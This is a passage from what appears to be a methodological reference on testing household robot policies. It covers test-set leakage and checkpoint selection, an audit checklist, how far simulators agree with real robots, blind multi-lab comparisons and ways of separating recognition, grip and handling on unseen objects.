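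**Choosing a checkpoint or seed on the test set.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of a policy from one point in training, and a seed is a number that sets the random choices in a training run. Scores vary by luck between checkpoints and between seeds, so picking the highest test score also picks good luck. Suppose a team trains eight equally good agents, each with true success rate p, and tests each on n games with independent results. The best of the eight scores will average roughly

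p + 1.42 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where 1.42 is the average of the largest of eight draws from a standard normal distribution. If p is 50%, the best score averages about 56% with 134 games and about 67% with 17.

In the original ALFWorld experiments, Shridhar and colleagues trained agents from eight seeds for each type of task and reported the one that did best in the text games, choosing separately for the seen and unseen sets. In another experiment they chose seeds by training score, which is fair. On unseen games, two-object tasks scored 65% with the first method and 24% with the second. Cleaning tasks scored 74% and 39%, and the averages over all six types were 67% and 51%.

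Selection probably does not explain all of that gap. For cooling tasks, the fair method gave the higher score, 100% against 91%, so something else must have differed between the experiments. A single agent trained on all six types scored 35% with the first method and 37% with the second, so the main result looks reliable. The separate scores for each task come from 17 to 31 games and look much less reliable. The earlier comparison of training in text and in simulated rooms needs the same caution because the researchers reported peak performance on each set.

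Robotics companies increasingly train new models on recordings of older models at work, including their test attempts. If a test kitchen or task stays the same from one model to the next, the new model may be trained on recordings of its own test. According to Ai and colleagues, Physical Intelligence trains π0.7 on such recordings but leaves out any made during evaluations focused on generalisation. Other developers who reuse test recordings should adopt the same rule and state it.

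### The air fryer

The air-fryer test of π0.7 shows that a search of the training data may not settle whether a task is new. The task had four steps, each worth one point: opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, putting it in and closing the fryer. The company found two related episodes, both from a home, and Ai and colleagues quote their labels. One is "push the frying basket into the airfryer", and the other describes putting the basket on the left side of the counter. The related public data came from DROID and showed a different robot.

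Judging by their labels, the two episodes cover at most the last of the four steps and some handling of the basket. The company adds that they look quite different from what the robot did in the test. But the model could also have learned about air fryers from other sources. Its training data included videos of people in which similar appliances appeared, and it started from a vision and language model trained on web data. In some runs, a separate image-generating model, also trained on web data, supplied pictures of what each step should look like when finished. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that the training data may contain related skills under a different label or as an incidental part of another task.

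Spoken coaching also makes the result harder to interpret. The robot partly succeeded when given a single instruction, and that attempt was the zero-shot test of the whole task. It did much better in the coached trials, but there a person gave it a series of instructions such as "open the air fryer with the left hand" and "pick up the sweet potato with the right hand".

The coached trials are evidence about the robot's movements, because it had to turn each instruction into an action on an unfamiliar appliance. They don't show that the robot could work out how to use an air fryer, since a person supplied the plan. The company's previous models performed very poorly even with coaching.

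The researchers then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy, which gave π0.7 the same kind of step-by-step instructions without a person. The system roughly matched the coached performance and needed no new demonstrations of movement. This is not zero-shot transfer as this reference defines it, because the system had trained on instructions from the test task, though it is a promising way to teach a robot. A report of the experiment should keep the three results separate: partial success from a single instruction, much better performance with a person coaching, and similar performance after training on the coaching.

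"Never trained on this" is therefore accurate only in a narrow sense. Physical Intelligence collected no demonstrations of loading food into an air fryer, but it found two robot episodes involving an air-fryer basket and some related public data, and nobody knows how much the model learned about air fryers from the web.

### Is overlap with pretraining a problem?

There are good reasons not to treat this kind of overlap as a fault. Developers pretrain on broad data so that the robot will know something about objects it has never handled. Ai and colleagues accept that their model may mainly be "remixing" skills from other situations, but argue that this is the essence of the generalisation they want. A robot that can do a chore nobody deliberately taught it benefits its owner whether or not it is remixing. Banning overlap would also be impractical, since a tester would need household objects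 that appear nowhere on the web.

Results on Language Rearrangement give some idea of how much pretraining can contribute. Szot and colleagues' agent, built on a pretrained language model, succeeded on 42% of the held-out tasks. A smaller agent of the same design, trained from scratch, succeeded on 17%, though the difference in size may account for part of the gap. ChatGPT, with no training on the tasks and no access to camera images, succeeded on 22%.

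This argument is persuasive for general knowledge, but it does not cover every kind of overlap. It helps to ask whether the advantage would still exist in a buyer's home. Training on thousands of pictures of air fryers will help a robot in any kitchen, so a test can fairly allow it. But if the robot practised in the test kitchen, or was selected using results from that kitchen, the advantage exists only there. A developer should remove these leaks or withdraw the claim.

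Legitimate overlap still needs measuring because it affects how widely a result applies. If π0.7 needs a couple of related episodes before it can use an appliance, it may fail with one that appears nowhere in its data. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth. The version without the varied data did significantly worse on short unseen tasks, even though both had trained on the same amount. This is good evidence that variety matters, but it does not show which episodes helped with which task. Retraining without the air-fryer episodes would test this more directly, but it would take considerable compute. An easier option is to sort the test tasks by how much related data the search found and report success for each group.

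### A short audit

Someone judging a published result can work through these steps in order:

1. **Identify the unit.** Find out whether the test held out trials, object instances, categories, rooms or homes, and compare that with the claim.
2. **Count the units.** Ask for the number of distinct rooms, objects and tasks in the training, validation and test sets, and confirm that none appears in two sets. A hundred trials in four rooms are still a test of four rooms.
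3. **Inspect the closest matches.** For each test item, or a random sample, look at the most similar item in training.
4. **Search all the training data.** Include pretraining data, videos of people and recordings of earlier tests. Record what the search found, which steps of the task it covers and which datasets were unavailable.
5. **Ask how the developer chose the final version.** If the checkpoint, seed or prompt won on the test set, ask for a new run on fresh rooms or objects.
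6. **Ask how often anyone ran the test.** Find out what the team changed after each run.
7. **Make some new items.** If the benchmark is public and the agent uses a pretrained language model, compare its scores on old and new items of similar difficulty.
8. **List any human help.** Coaching, maps of the room and lists of visible objects all belong in the description of the result.
9. **Rewrite the claim.** Disclose overlap that would also exist in a buyer's home, and discard results that depended on access to the test itself. Where the developer can't answer, write "unknown".

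An outsider can often do the first two steps from the paper alone. Most of the others need the developer's cooperation, so developers should publish the answers with the score.

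## Choosing between simulators, mock rooms and real homes

Once a tester has a clean held-out split, they have to choose whether to run the trials in a simulator, a mock room (a staged real room used for repeatable tests) or real homes whose occupants have agreed to take part. Cheaper settings allow many more trials but are less like the homes that most claims are about.

| | Simulator | Mock room | Real home |
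|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | Computing time, once someone has built the scene | Staff time to reset and supervise | Staff time, travel and access |
| Repeatability | Identical starting states | Close, with small differences in position and lighting | Fair within one visit, poor between homes |
| Variety | Up to hundreds of thousands of scenes | A few rooms, though objects can change | As many homes as staff can visit |
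| Realism | Approximate images and physics | Real physics in a layout the tester chose | Complete |
| Claim it can support | Which policy is better, if the test has been validated | Success in rooms like these | Success in homes like those sampled |

Physical trials take a lot of labour. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used up to 30 full-time operators over 41 days to record about 13,900 attempts on real robots, or about eleven per operator per day if all 30 worked every day. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) provides 2,000 simulated test cases for each task. At the RoboColosseum pace, one operator would need about 180 days to run that many trials of a single policy on a real robot.

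Mock rooms are a compromise between simulators and real homes. The gripper touches real objects, and staff can restore the same scene for each policy. The main weakness is that the tester furnished the room, possibly with the robot's abilities in mind. Physical Intelligence found that π0.5's results in mock and real homes broadly agreed, but another company's mock rooms might be less representative.

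### Validating a simulated test

To validate a simulated test, a tester runs the same policies in simulation and on real robots, then checks whether the simulator ranks the policies in the same order as the real tests and whether its success rates match the real ones.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares policies' simulated and real success rates using the Pearson correlation, r, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). To calculate the MMRV, the tester takes each policy and finds all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. The policy's score is the largest difference in real success rate between it and any of those others, or zero if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these scores over all the policies, so swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates raises it only slightly.

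Neither measure checks the rates themselves. A simple one that does is the mean absolute difference:

(1/N) × the sum over N policies of |R_i − S_i|

Suppose four policies get these results:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
| B | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| C | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| D | 20% | 15% | 5 points |

The ranking is perfect, so MMRV is 0. Each simulated rate is half the real rate plus five points, so r is exactly 1, but the simulated rates are still off by 20 points on average. If the simulator had swapped the scores of B and C, B and C would each have a rank violation of 20 points, and MMRV would be 10 points.

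This simulator would be good enough for choosing between the policies, but a buyer who relied on its 45% success rate for policy A would badly underestimate that policy. The simulator would also understate a generalisation gap. If the same relationship held for familiar and unseen objects, a real fall from 80% to 40% would appear as a fall from 45% to 25%.

### How well simulation and reality agree

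SIMPLER, a set of simulated tests from 2024, was the first to show that simulation could be used to evaluate manipulation policies built for real robots. It pasted simulated objects and a simulated robot arm over a photograph of the real scene. This method only works if the camera stays still, so it can't test most current policies, which use a camera on the robot's wrist. Jain and colleagues add that SIMPLER's scores don't correlate well with the real performance of recent general-purpose policies.

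PolaRiS rebuilds the whole scene in 3D instead. A person films the room for a few minutes, and software fits many small coloured discs to the frames, a technique called Gaussian splatting. The result looks realistic from any angle. The software also extracts solid surfaces for a physics simulator, and a generative model turns photographs of objects into 3D models. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

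Jain and colleagues built simulated copies of six real scenes and ran each policy 20 times in the real scene and 50 times in the copy. The correlation (r) between real and simulated results across the policies averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. LIBERO, an older simulated benchmark that many papers still use, was a much poorer guide to real performance. Nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95% on it, although some did well on the real robot and others did poorly.

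The policies needed extra training before PolaRiS scores could rank them accurately. Jain and colleagues trained each one for 1,000 more steps on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations. The simulated demonstrations came from 15 other scenes with different objects, so the test scenes remained unseen. An outsider who can't retrain a company's policy can't use this method. A correlation across a handful of policies is also imprecise. With five policies, a measured r of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.99.

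MolmoSpaces tests published policies without further training on its scenes. It is also far larger than earlier simulators, at least in scenes and objects, according to counts by Kim and colleagues:

| Simulator | Scenes | Objects | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoSpaces | 232,000 | 130,000 | 8 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 50 | 9,318 | 1,000 |
| RoboCasa | 120 | 2,509 | 100 |
| LIBERO | 20 | – | 130 |

Software generated almost all of the MolmoSpaces scenes, and people designed only about 120 of the rooms. Its eight tasks are short, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer, while BEHAVIOR-1K covers a thousand everyday activities. Papers also define "task" differently. Kim and colleagues describe RoboCasa and its successor, RoboCasa365, as limited to single rooms. However many scenes or tasks a simulator has, its scores must be compared with results from real robots before they count as evidence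 about how real robots perform.

Kim and colleagues made that comparison for MolmoSpaces using results from *RoboArena*, a network of real robots at seven universities set up by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025). For picking up objects, r was 0.96 over 752 real tasks. The real and simulated scenes were different, so this is evidence that the averages agree but little evidence about any one scene. The real scores also included partial credit, so they can't be used to check the simulated success rates. The correlations for opening and closing were positive but much less certain. PolaRiS results also correlated with RoboArena results, at 0.98.

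Simulated and real success rates can also agree. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) reports picking success rates of 80% in simulation and 83% in reality for one policy, and 21% and 25% for another, though the robots were not all the same.

A tester should also check how the simulator defines success. MolmoSpaces counts an object as picked up once it has risen one centimetre, and a drawer as opened once it is 15% open. Kim and colleagues found that policies sometimes reached a successful state and then undid it before the trial ended.

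A simulator's validation against real robots can also stop applying once developers train policies in that simulator. MolmoSpaces was validated with policies trained largely on real data. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) uses it both for reinforcement learning and for testing on unseen tasks. A policy trained this way may learn to exploit flaws in the simulated physics, so its simulated score could rise without improvement on a real robot. Anyone applying such a result to real homes should first repeat the validation with the newly trained policy.

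### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A tester can combine a large biased sample with a small unbiased one. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called SureSim. The method uses prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that corrects a large set of easily obtained predictions with a small set of accurate measurements.

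The tester runs n trials both on the real robot and in a simulated copy, and N more in simulation only. Let y be a real result and f a simulated one, each scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The simplest version of the estimate is

estimate = (average of f over the N extra trials) + (average of y − f over the n paired trials)

The second term measures how far the simulator is off and corrects for it.

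For example, suppose a tester tries a robot on 50 unseen objects in both settings:

| | Simulated success | Simulated failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Real success** | 30 | 0 |
| **Real failure** | 10 | 10 |

The robot succeeds on 60% of the objects in reality and 80% in simulation. On 1,000 more simulated objects, it succeeds on 75%. The estimated real success rate is 75% + (60% − 80%) = 55%.

The gain is in precision. The standard error, a measure of how much an estimate would vary between repeats of the test, is

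√(variance of (y − f) / n + variance of f / N) = √(0.16/50 + 0.19/1,000) = 5.8 points

With the 50 real trials alone, the error would be √(0.24/50) = 6.9 points. Matching the combined estimate would take about 71 real trials, so the simulator saves about 21. More simulation would hardly help, because even unlimited simulated trials would leave an error of 5.7 points, which comes from the 50 paired trials.

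The number of real trials saved depends on whether the simulator fails on the same objects as the real robot. Suppose the overall success rates were still 60% and 80%, but two of the real successes were on objects that failed in simulation. The variance of y − f would rise from 0.16 to 0.24, the same as the variance of the real results, so the simulator would save no real trials.

Badithela and colleagues ran experiments with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used 60 paired trials in each analysis. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested it on the other objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the method saved more than 25% of the real trials. For a version of π0 trained on seven objects and tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20%. These savings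 came from a more efficient version of the estimate that pools all the simulated trials.

They then left out the fourth starting position, which was harder than the rest. The correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly identified the hard position, but within the other three it did not usefully predict which trials would go well. This matters for claims about unseen objects, because a simulator can rank policies accurately, as PolaRiS does, without being able to predict which objects a given policy will drop.

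The method also assumes that the paired and extra trials come from the same range of conditions. Badithela and colleagues could only approximate this. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models existed, so they took most of their extra objects from RoboCasa's library. They removed object types that had no real counterpart in the test, which is sensible but narrows the claim.

The method also needs enough simulated trials. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that SureSim was less accurate than a plain average of the real results with 30 paired trials and 20 extra simulated ones. SureSim was tuned little for that comparison, which may have contributed, but the small number of simulated trials is a simpler explanation. With the rates in the example above, the formula gives a standard error of 12 points for the simple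 combined estimate and 9 points for the 30 real trials alone. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same kind of correction to tasks that need fine finger movements, in scenes rebuilt with Gaussian splatting.

### Blind tests by other laboratories

Real-world testing becomes more varied when several laboratories share the work. In RoboArena, an evaluator at one of seven universities sets up any scene and task they like, and a central server assigns two policies at random. The evaluator sees only the policies' network addresses, not their identities. They run one policy after the other from closely matched starting states, score each one's progress and say which did better.

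Atreya and colleagues collected 612 such comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they had evaluators run the other five policies on each task as well, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to this full ranking than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. This is some of the best evidence that a small staged test can misrank general-purpose policies. However, the check somewhat favors RoboArena because the full ranking used the same tasks and evaluators as the paired comparisons.

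Blind trials make it harder for an evaluator to favour a policy, even unconsciously, for example by giving it a second chance after a bad start. Outside evaluators also prevent the developer from choosing tasks that suit the robot. RoboColosseum shows why both matter. Some of its authors helped develop MolmoAct2, which ranked first among the five VLAs in every task category. Biased scoring is unlikely to explain this result, since the operators didn't know which policy they were running. But MolmoAct2 may have had an advantage that blinding can't remove, because on two of the robots the competing VLAs had been trained on datasets from the MolmoAct2 project, which may have suited that model best.

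RoboColosseum made 5,699 comparisons of eight systems at 124 sites, including homes, offices, parks and factories. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its trials in any category. The operators invented the tasks, and many were hard. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks they rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty and 0.4% on those they rated 9 or 10. Physical Intelligence reported much higher figures for π0.5, but it used a different robot and chose the tasks itself.

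Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depended on the sites by repeatedly splitting the sites into two halves and ranking the systems separately in each. For two kinds of robot, about 85% of pairs of systems ranked in the same order in both halves. For a third, a cheap single arm, only 59% did, when guessing would give 50%, so a ranking from half of those sites would be almost no help in predicting the ranking in the other half.

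In a separate part of the study, each VLA trained on 100 demonstrations per task, recorded at the test site, before its trials. On one robot, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs without this training and first with it. The tasks differed between the two parts, so the training may not explain the whole change. As in the Bridge V2 tests, scores after on-site training don't measure zero-shot transfer.

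Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that RoboArena is badly suited to changing one condition at a time, because evaluators vary everything between comparisons. A simulator or mock room is better for that. RoboArena also lets developers host their policies on their own servers, which helps companies keep a model private. But those servers receive the camera images from every trial, so a new model could be trained on recordings of its own test, the leak described earlier.

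### What simulators leave out

Simulators handle rigid objects best, and most of the validation results above involve such objects. Jain and colleagues say that PolaRiS covers only a small part of what RoboArena tests because soft materials and complex contact remain difficult to simulate. One of their six tasks tells the robot to scrub a frying pan with a sponge, but the robot gets full marks once the sponge is in the pan, so the score doesn't depend on scrubbing, water or grease. None of the eight MolmoSpaces tasks involves cloth or liquids. Real tests can include both, and RoboColosseum's included towels, clothes and pouring.

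Friction and weight are hard to get right in simulation, even for rigid objects. Jain and colleagues used the simulator's default contact settings and let users estimate each object's mass. Kim and colleagues checked masses against estimates from a language model. These shortcuts are reasonable, but they give a greasy plate the same friction as a clean one. Some older simulators avoid the problem with "magic grasps", which attach the object directly to the gripper.

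Simulators can reproduce a sensor fault if someone thinks to include it. When Kim and colleagues blocked the simulated wrist camera, π0.5's success rate at picking up objects fell to 2%. It was 20% when they blocked the external camera instead. Real homes also produce faults that the tester didn't anticipate, such as steam on a lens or a camera knocked out of position.

These gaps can push a simulated score in either direction. Imperfect images tend to lower it. Jain and colleagues ran one policy with real movements but simulated images, and its performance fell by about 25% over three tasks. With real images and simulated movements, it didn't fall at all. The second result is reassuring for the objects they used, but it doesn't extend to wet glasses or limp cloth, where simplified physics could easily make a grasp look more secure than it is. The two errors can also cancel out, so a simulated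 score may match the real one even when the images and physics are both inaccurate.

A simulator's omissions probably make scores on unseen objects too high. Kim and colleagues removed objects that wouldn't lie still and kept only tasks that were possible for the robot, so that every failure would be the policy's fault. Homes contain many objects that such a filter would reject. Suppose a policy succeeds on 70% of unseen rigid objects but only 20% of soft, wet or slippery ones. If a fifth of the objects in a home are soft, wet or slippery, its success rate there is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%.

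Prediction-powered estimates don't solve this problem if the paired trials also use only dry, rigid objects, because the correction then can't account for the simulator's errors on other kinds of objects. A tester who wants to make claims about household objects in general should include damp cloths and greasy pans in the real trials, and report those results separately if the simulator can't represent them.

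## Testing on unseen objects

To fetch an unfamiliar object, a robot has to recognise which item the instruction names, choose where to grip it, and cope with its weight, stiffness or moving parts. A robot sent for a grill lighter may pick up a screwdriver, or it may find the lighter but grip it so near one end that it swings loose. A grip on a bottle may look secure but fail because the bottle is full. These failures need different remedies, but most published tests combine them in a single success rate.

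### Separating the three abilities

If a task needs all three abilities, then

success = P(right object) × P(secure grip, given the right object) × P(task finished, given both)

Two robots can have the same success rate for quite different reasons, as in this invented example:

| | Right object | Secure grip | Task finished | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 60% | 95% | 95% | 54% |
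| Robot B | 95% | 60% | 95% | 54% |

Being able to tap the right object on a phone screen would make robot A useful to its owner, but would hardly help the owner of robot B.

A tester can measure each ability separately:

- **Recognition:** put several objects within reach, name one, and record which one the robot picks up.
- **Grip:** show the robot which object to take, then record whether it lifts the object and keeps hold of it.
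- **Physical handling:** keep the appearance the same and change the physical properties, for example by using an empty carton and a full one. For objects with moving parts, score what happens after the robot has taken hold.

Tests can never perfectly separate failures to understand an instruction from failures to carry it out. A robot that knocks over the wrong cup may have misunderstood the instruction or aimed badly, so someone should review the video of unclear failures.

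### Recognising a named object

In the main object experiment on π0.5, Black and colleagues put five objects in front of the robot and told it to move one of them, in two kitchens that were not in its training data. The target was the furthest away, so a policy that ignored the instruction should have chosen correctly about 20% of the time. The researchers recorded how often the robot chose the right object and how often it also put it in the right place.

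The objects from familiar categories were new examples of kinds of object in the training data. Those for the drawer were tongs, a serving spoon, a can opener, scissors and a mustard bottle, and those for the sink were a cup, bowl, plate, plastic spoon and cutting board. The objects from unseen categories were a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles.

The researchers also trained versions of the model without certain types of data. Black and colleagues give these results, to which the table adds the share of correctly chosen objects that the robot went on to place correctly:

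| Training data | Familiar: right object | Familiar: placed | Share placed | Unseen: right object | Unseen: placed | Share placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 97% | 94% | 94% | 100% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 95% | 80% | 74% | 93% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 74% | 67% | 91% | 67% | 49% | 73% |
| No data from stationary robots in homes | 66% | 57% | 86% | 33% | 31% | 94% |

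The full model's failures were nearly all failures to choose the right object. Once it had chosen correctly, it almost always finished the job.

The web data consisted of captioned images, questions about images, and images with objects marked. Removing it made almost no difference for familiar categories, but for unseen ones the robot's rate of correct choices fell by 14 points and its success rate by 20. Black and colleagues suggest that the web data taught the model what unfamiliar objects are called, which fits this pattern well. The version without web data still started from a vision and language model trained on the web, so its score of 80% doesn't show how much a robot can learn about new objects from robot data alone.

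The two kinds of robot data seem to have helped in different ways, which a single success rate would not have shown. Without the recordings from stationary robots in homes, the model's choices among unseen objects were not far above chance. Without the laboratory data, it chose better but often failed to place the object it had chosen.

Black and colleagues also trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, with the same number of distinct training samples for each version. Both measures rose steadily with the number of locations, and rose faster for familiar categories than for unseen ones. The researchers point out that each new home also brings new household items. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of seeing more rooms from that of seeing more objects.

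The 94% score is strong evidence about recognition but much weaker evidence about physical handling. All five unseen objects were small, fairly rigid and easy to fit in a drawer, and the robot did not have to operate any of them. Each object also accounts for about a fifth of the score, so replacing the funnel with something floppy or heavy could have changed the result considerably.

### New examples and new kinds

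In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested the same distinction in simulation, with more objects and separate sets of tasks for new examples and new categories. They built single-arm and two-arm versions. Before testing, they trained each VLA further on about 7,000 demonstrations of 70 single-arm or 57 two-arm tasks, so "new" here means absent from those demonstrations.

With a single arm, π0.5 succeeded in 62.8% of trials on familiar tasks, 55.4% with new examples of familiar objects and 26.4% with new kinds of object. If a paper reported only one of the last two results as its "unseen object" score, that score would be more than twice as high for new examples as for new kinds.

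Every scene contained several tasks that the robot could plausibly do. The simulator recorded whether a failed attempt had completed one of the others, such as putting the wrong fruit on the plate. Wilcox and colleagues define the language-following rate as

L = S / (S + D)

where S is the rate of completing the right task and D the rate of completing a wrong one. Rearranging this gives D = S × (1 − L) / L, and the remaining trials are those in which the robot completed neither. The approximate results for the two-armed tests are:

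| Policy | Objects | Right task | Wrong task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Familiar | 69% | 5% | 26% |
| | New examples | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| | New kinds | 19% | 46% | 35% |
| GR00T N1.6 | Familiar | 47% | 7% | 46% |
| | New examples | 37% | 13% | 50% |
| | New kinds | 26% | 21% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Familiar | 41% | 15% | 44% |
| | New examples | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| | New kinds | 52% | 14% | 34% |

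With new kinds of objects, π0.5 completed the wrong task more than twice as often as the right one. It could evidently still grip and move things, so most of the extra failures look like recognition failures. GR00T N1.6, a VLA from NVIDIA, chose better but more often completed neither task. Wilcox and colleagues suggest that it kept more of its general knowledge because its vision and language component was frozen, so the robot training did not alter it. They acknowledge that the "neither" column is ambiguous because it combines failed attempts at the right task with failed attempts at the wrong one.

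The third model, the general-purpose GPT-6.1-Sol, controlled the arms by calling software tools. It was not trained on MESA's demonstrations, so the labels "familiar" and "new" don't really apply to it. Its scores are a rough check on whether the three sets of tasks are equally hard. It did best on the set with new kinds of object, perhaps because that set involves simpler movements. On the familiar set, it succeeded at 64.1% of pick-and-place tasks but only 13.1% of tasks with moving parts such as doors. If the set with new kinds of object is easier, the falls in π0.5's and GR00T's scores understate the effect of unfamiliar objects. GPT-6.1-Sol had 10 attempts per task and the other models had 50, so its scores are less precise.

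π0.5 scored 94% with unseen categories in real kitchens but below 30% in MESA. Further training on a narrow set of tasks may have weakened its general knowledge. The other objects in the scene probably mattered too. MESA's scenes always include objects that the policy has practised moving, while the five objects in the real test were apparently all unfamiliar. The Google policy tested inside a video-generating model also tended to reach for familiar objects when asked for unfamiliar ones. A test of recognition should therefore include familiar objects beside the unseen one, since most real kitchens would contain both.

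Training π0.5 on more varied tasks did not make a statistically significant difference to its success rate with new kinds of object, which went from 26.4% to 23.0%. Wilcox and colleagues added demonstrations of 736 more single-arm tasks, which used the same verbs with different objects, and kept the number of training steps the same.

### Gripping an object someone else has found

Another way to separate recognition from grip is to have a person do the recognising. Cui and colleagues built small policies, called Contact-Anchored Policies, that take no verbal instructions. A person selects a point on the target object in the first camera image. The system converts this point into a position in space, and the policy guides the gripper towards it. The training data was 23 hours of demonstrations recorded with a handheld gripper.

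The picking test used five unseen scenes, including a kitchen, a couch and a storage cabinet. Each scene had its own five unseen objects, and the robot attempted each object ten times from slightly different starting positions. It succeeded in 83% of the 250 trials. The robot also tried ten times to open and ten times to close each of five unseen cabinet doors and five unseen drawers. It succeeded in 81 of the 100 attempts at opening and 96 of the 100 at closing.

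Because a person had identified the object, these failures were failures to grip or move it. For the same reason, the tests can't show that the robot would find the right object by itself. The contact point also helps with the grip, because it marks where to touch. A version that used only the camera image succeeded in 58% of closing trials, compared with 96% for the version with a contact point. An open drawer is obvious in the image, so difficulty identifying the target can't explain much of that difference. In summary, the main result is that the robot can pick up most unseen objects once someone has shown it where to touch them.

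Cui and colleagues then replaced the person with a vision-language model that pointed to the object from a written description. Success rates were almost unchanged, at 81% for picking, 80% for opening and 97% for closing. Recognition was therefore not a serious obstacle in those scenes, though it might be in more crowded ones. In simulation, the versions that relied on such models picked up the wrong object more often as the researchers added other objects, while the version given exact contact points succeeded about as often as it had without them.

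The researchers also compared this automatic version with a version of π0.5 on ten unseen objects. Both used the same model of arm, but with different grippers and cameras. The Contact-Anchored Policy succeeded in 81% of trials and π0.5 in 25%. Poor recognition, poor grip or unsuitable hardware could explain π0.5's failures. To find out, a tester would need to record which object it reached for.

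A test of opening alone can miss problems that moving parts cause. In another experiment, the robot had to open a cabinet, take out a bag of coffee beans, put it down and close the door. It opened the cabinet in all ten trials but finished the task in only six. In most of the failures, the door was only partly open. The model that checked the robot's work classified this as a success, and the robot then hit the door while reaching for the bag. A tester should count a door as open only if the robot can get the object out.

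### Shape and transfer between objects

An average over unseen objects can also hide big differences between them. Korniak and colleagues trained π0.5 further, by trial and reward, on picking tasks in the MolmoSpaces simulator. The largest training set had 12 kinds of object, each in 12 scenes. They then tested the resulting models on six other kinds of object, each in eight scenes. These objects were unseen only in the further training, since π0.5's earlier training data certainly included some of them, such as forks and knives.

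Two of the methods compared train a "critic", a separate model that estimates how well a proposed movement will turn out. The first generates 32 possible movements at each step and carries out the one the critic rates highest, leaving the policy unchanged. The second uses the critic's ratings to change the policy. With enough variety in training, critic-based methods raised success on the unseen objects by up to 39 points on average.

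Much of the improvement depended on the objects' shape. Success with forks and knives rose substantially once the training set included spatulas, which need a similar grip. When the researchers added objects such as soap dispensers and salt shakers to the training set, the method that leaves the policy unchanged improved from 24% to 44% on wine bottles and from 29% to 42% on atomisers. The method that changes the policy improved from 42% to 58% on atomisers, but its success rate on wine bottles was only 12%, well below that of π0.5 before the extra practice. A buyer who saw only the average would not know that the robot had become worse at picking up wine bottles.

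Korniak and colleagues also varied scenes and objects separately, which the π0.5 experiment on training locations did not do. Practice with a single object in 16 scenes barely helped with new objects, while practice with more kinds of object, in one scene each, helped with both new objects and new scenes. This suggests that the household items in each new home may have contributed a good deal to π0.5's improvement. The evidence is indirect, because Korniak and colleagues' experiment used a different kind of training and ran entirely in simulation.

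### When everything is new at once

In *RDT2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a policy when the object, room, instruction wording and robot were all new to it. They trained the policy, a VLA, on more than 10,000 hours of recordings of people using handheld grippers, mostly in homes, with no data from robots. They then ran it on two robot arms in three laboratory scenes that were not in the training data, with more than 100 newly bought objects and reworded instructions. The tasks were picking up an object, moving it to a named place, wiping, shaking a bottle and pressing a key on a keyboard.

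In the picking task, six objects lay in a random arrangement and the instruction named one of them. The robot had to lift that object at least 10 centimetres and hold it for three seconds. Liu and colleagues ran 256 trials per task, plus a set of 1,000 for picking, far more than most real-robot studies run. They say the model could do all five tasks to some extent, though "the success rate is not high".

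Any of the four new elements, alone or in combination, could have caused a failure. The arm might have moved differently from a human hand, the laboratory might have confused the cameras, the wording might have been too unusual, or the object might have been hard to recognise or grip. The scoring rule makes the cause harder to identify because it counts reaching for the wrong object and dropping the right one as the same failure. Running 1,000 trials makes the success rate more precise but doesn't separate these causes. That would require comparison trials, for instance with familiar objects in the same laboratory on the same arm.

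"Unseen" also overstates how new the robot was, because both arms carried the same model of gripper and camera as the handheld devices. The test objects were newly bought, but many probably belonged to familiar categories, since the training data covered thousands of objects. Success with four changes at once is still good evidence that a robot can handle them together, which matters to a buyer.

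Another experiment by Liu and colleagues is easier to interpret because the robot didn't have to recognise a named item among other objects. They gave RDT2 extra training on 200 demonstrations of folding a long-sleeved shirt, then tested it on three shirts that differed from the training ones in colour, texture and size. Success fell from 77% to 51%, and for π0.5, with the same extra training, from 36% to 15%. The fall could still come from the shirts' appearance or from the way their cloth moves. Testing shirts that differ only in colour would help to separate these causes.

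### Choosing the test objects

Developers chose the objects in most of these tests, and small choices can have large effects on the results. A team that tested only forks, knives and bowls would have missed the problem with wine bottles. Even an honest choice can mislead, because developers naturally think of objects that suit the gripper they work with every day.

A better starting point is a list of what people own. To test a claim about clearing kitchens, a tester can visit a sample of homes, list every object the chore might involve, and draw test objects from the list at random. The tester can reasonably leave out objects beyond the robot's limits, such as a casserole dish too heavy for its arm. The developer should state those limits before seeing the list, and the report should include the number of objects excluded because of them.

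A purely random sample will consist mostly of common things like plates and mugs. To make sure that the difficult objects appear too, the tester can stratify the list, which means dividing it into groups and sampling from each. The evidence above suggests three ways of grouping:

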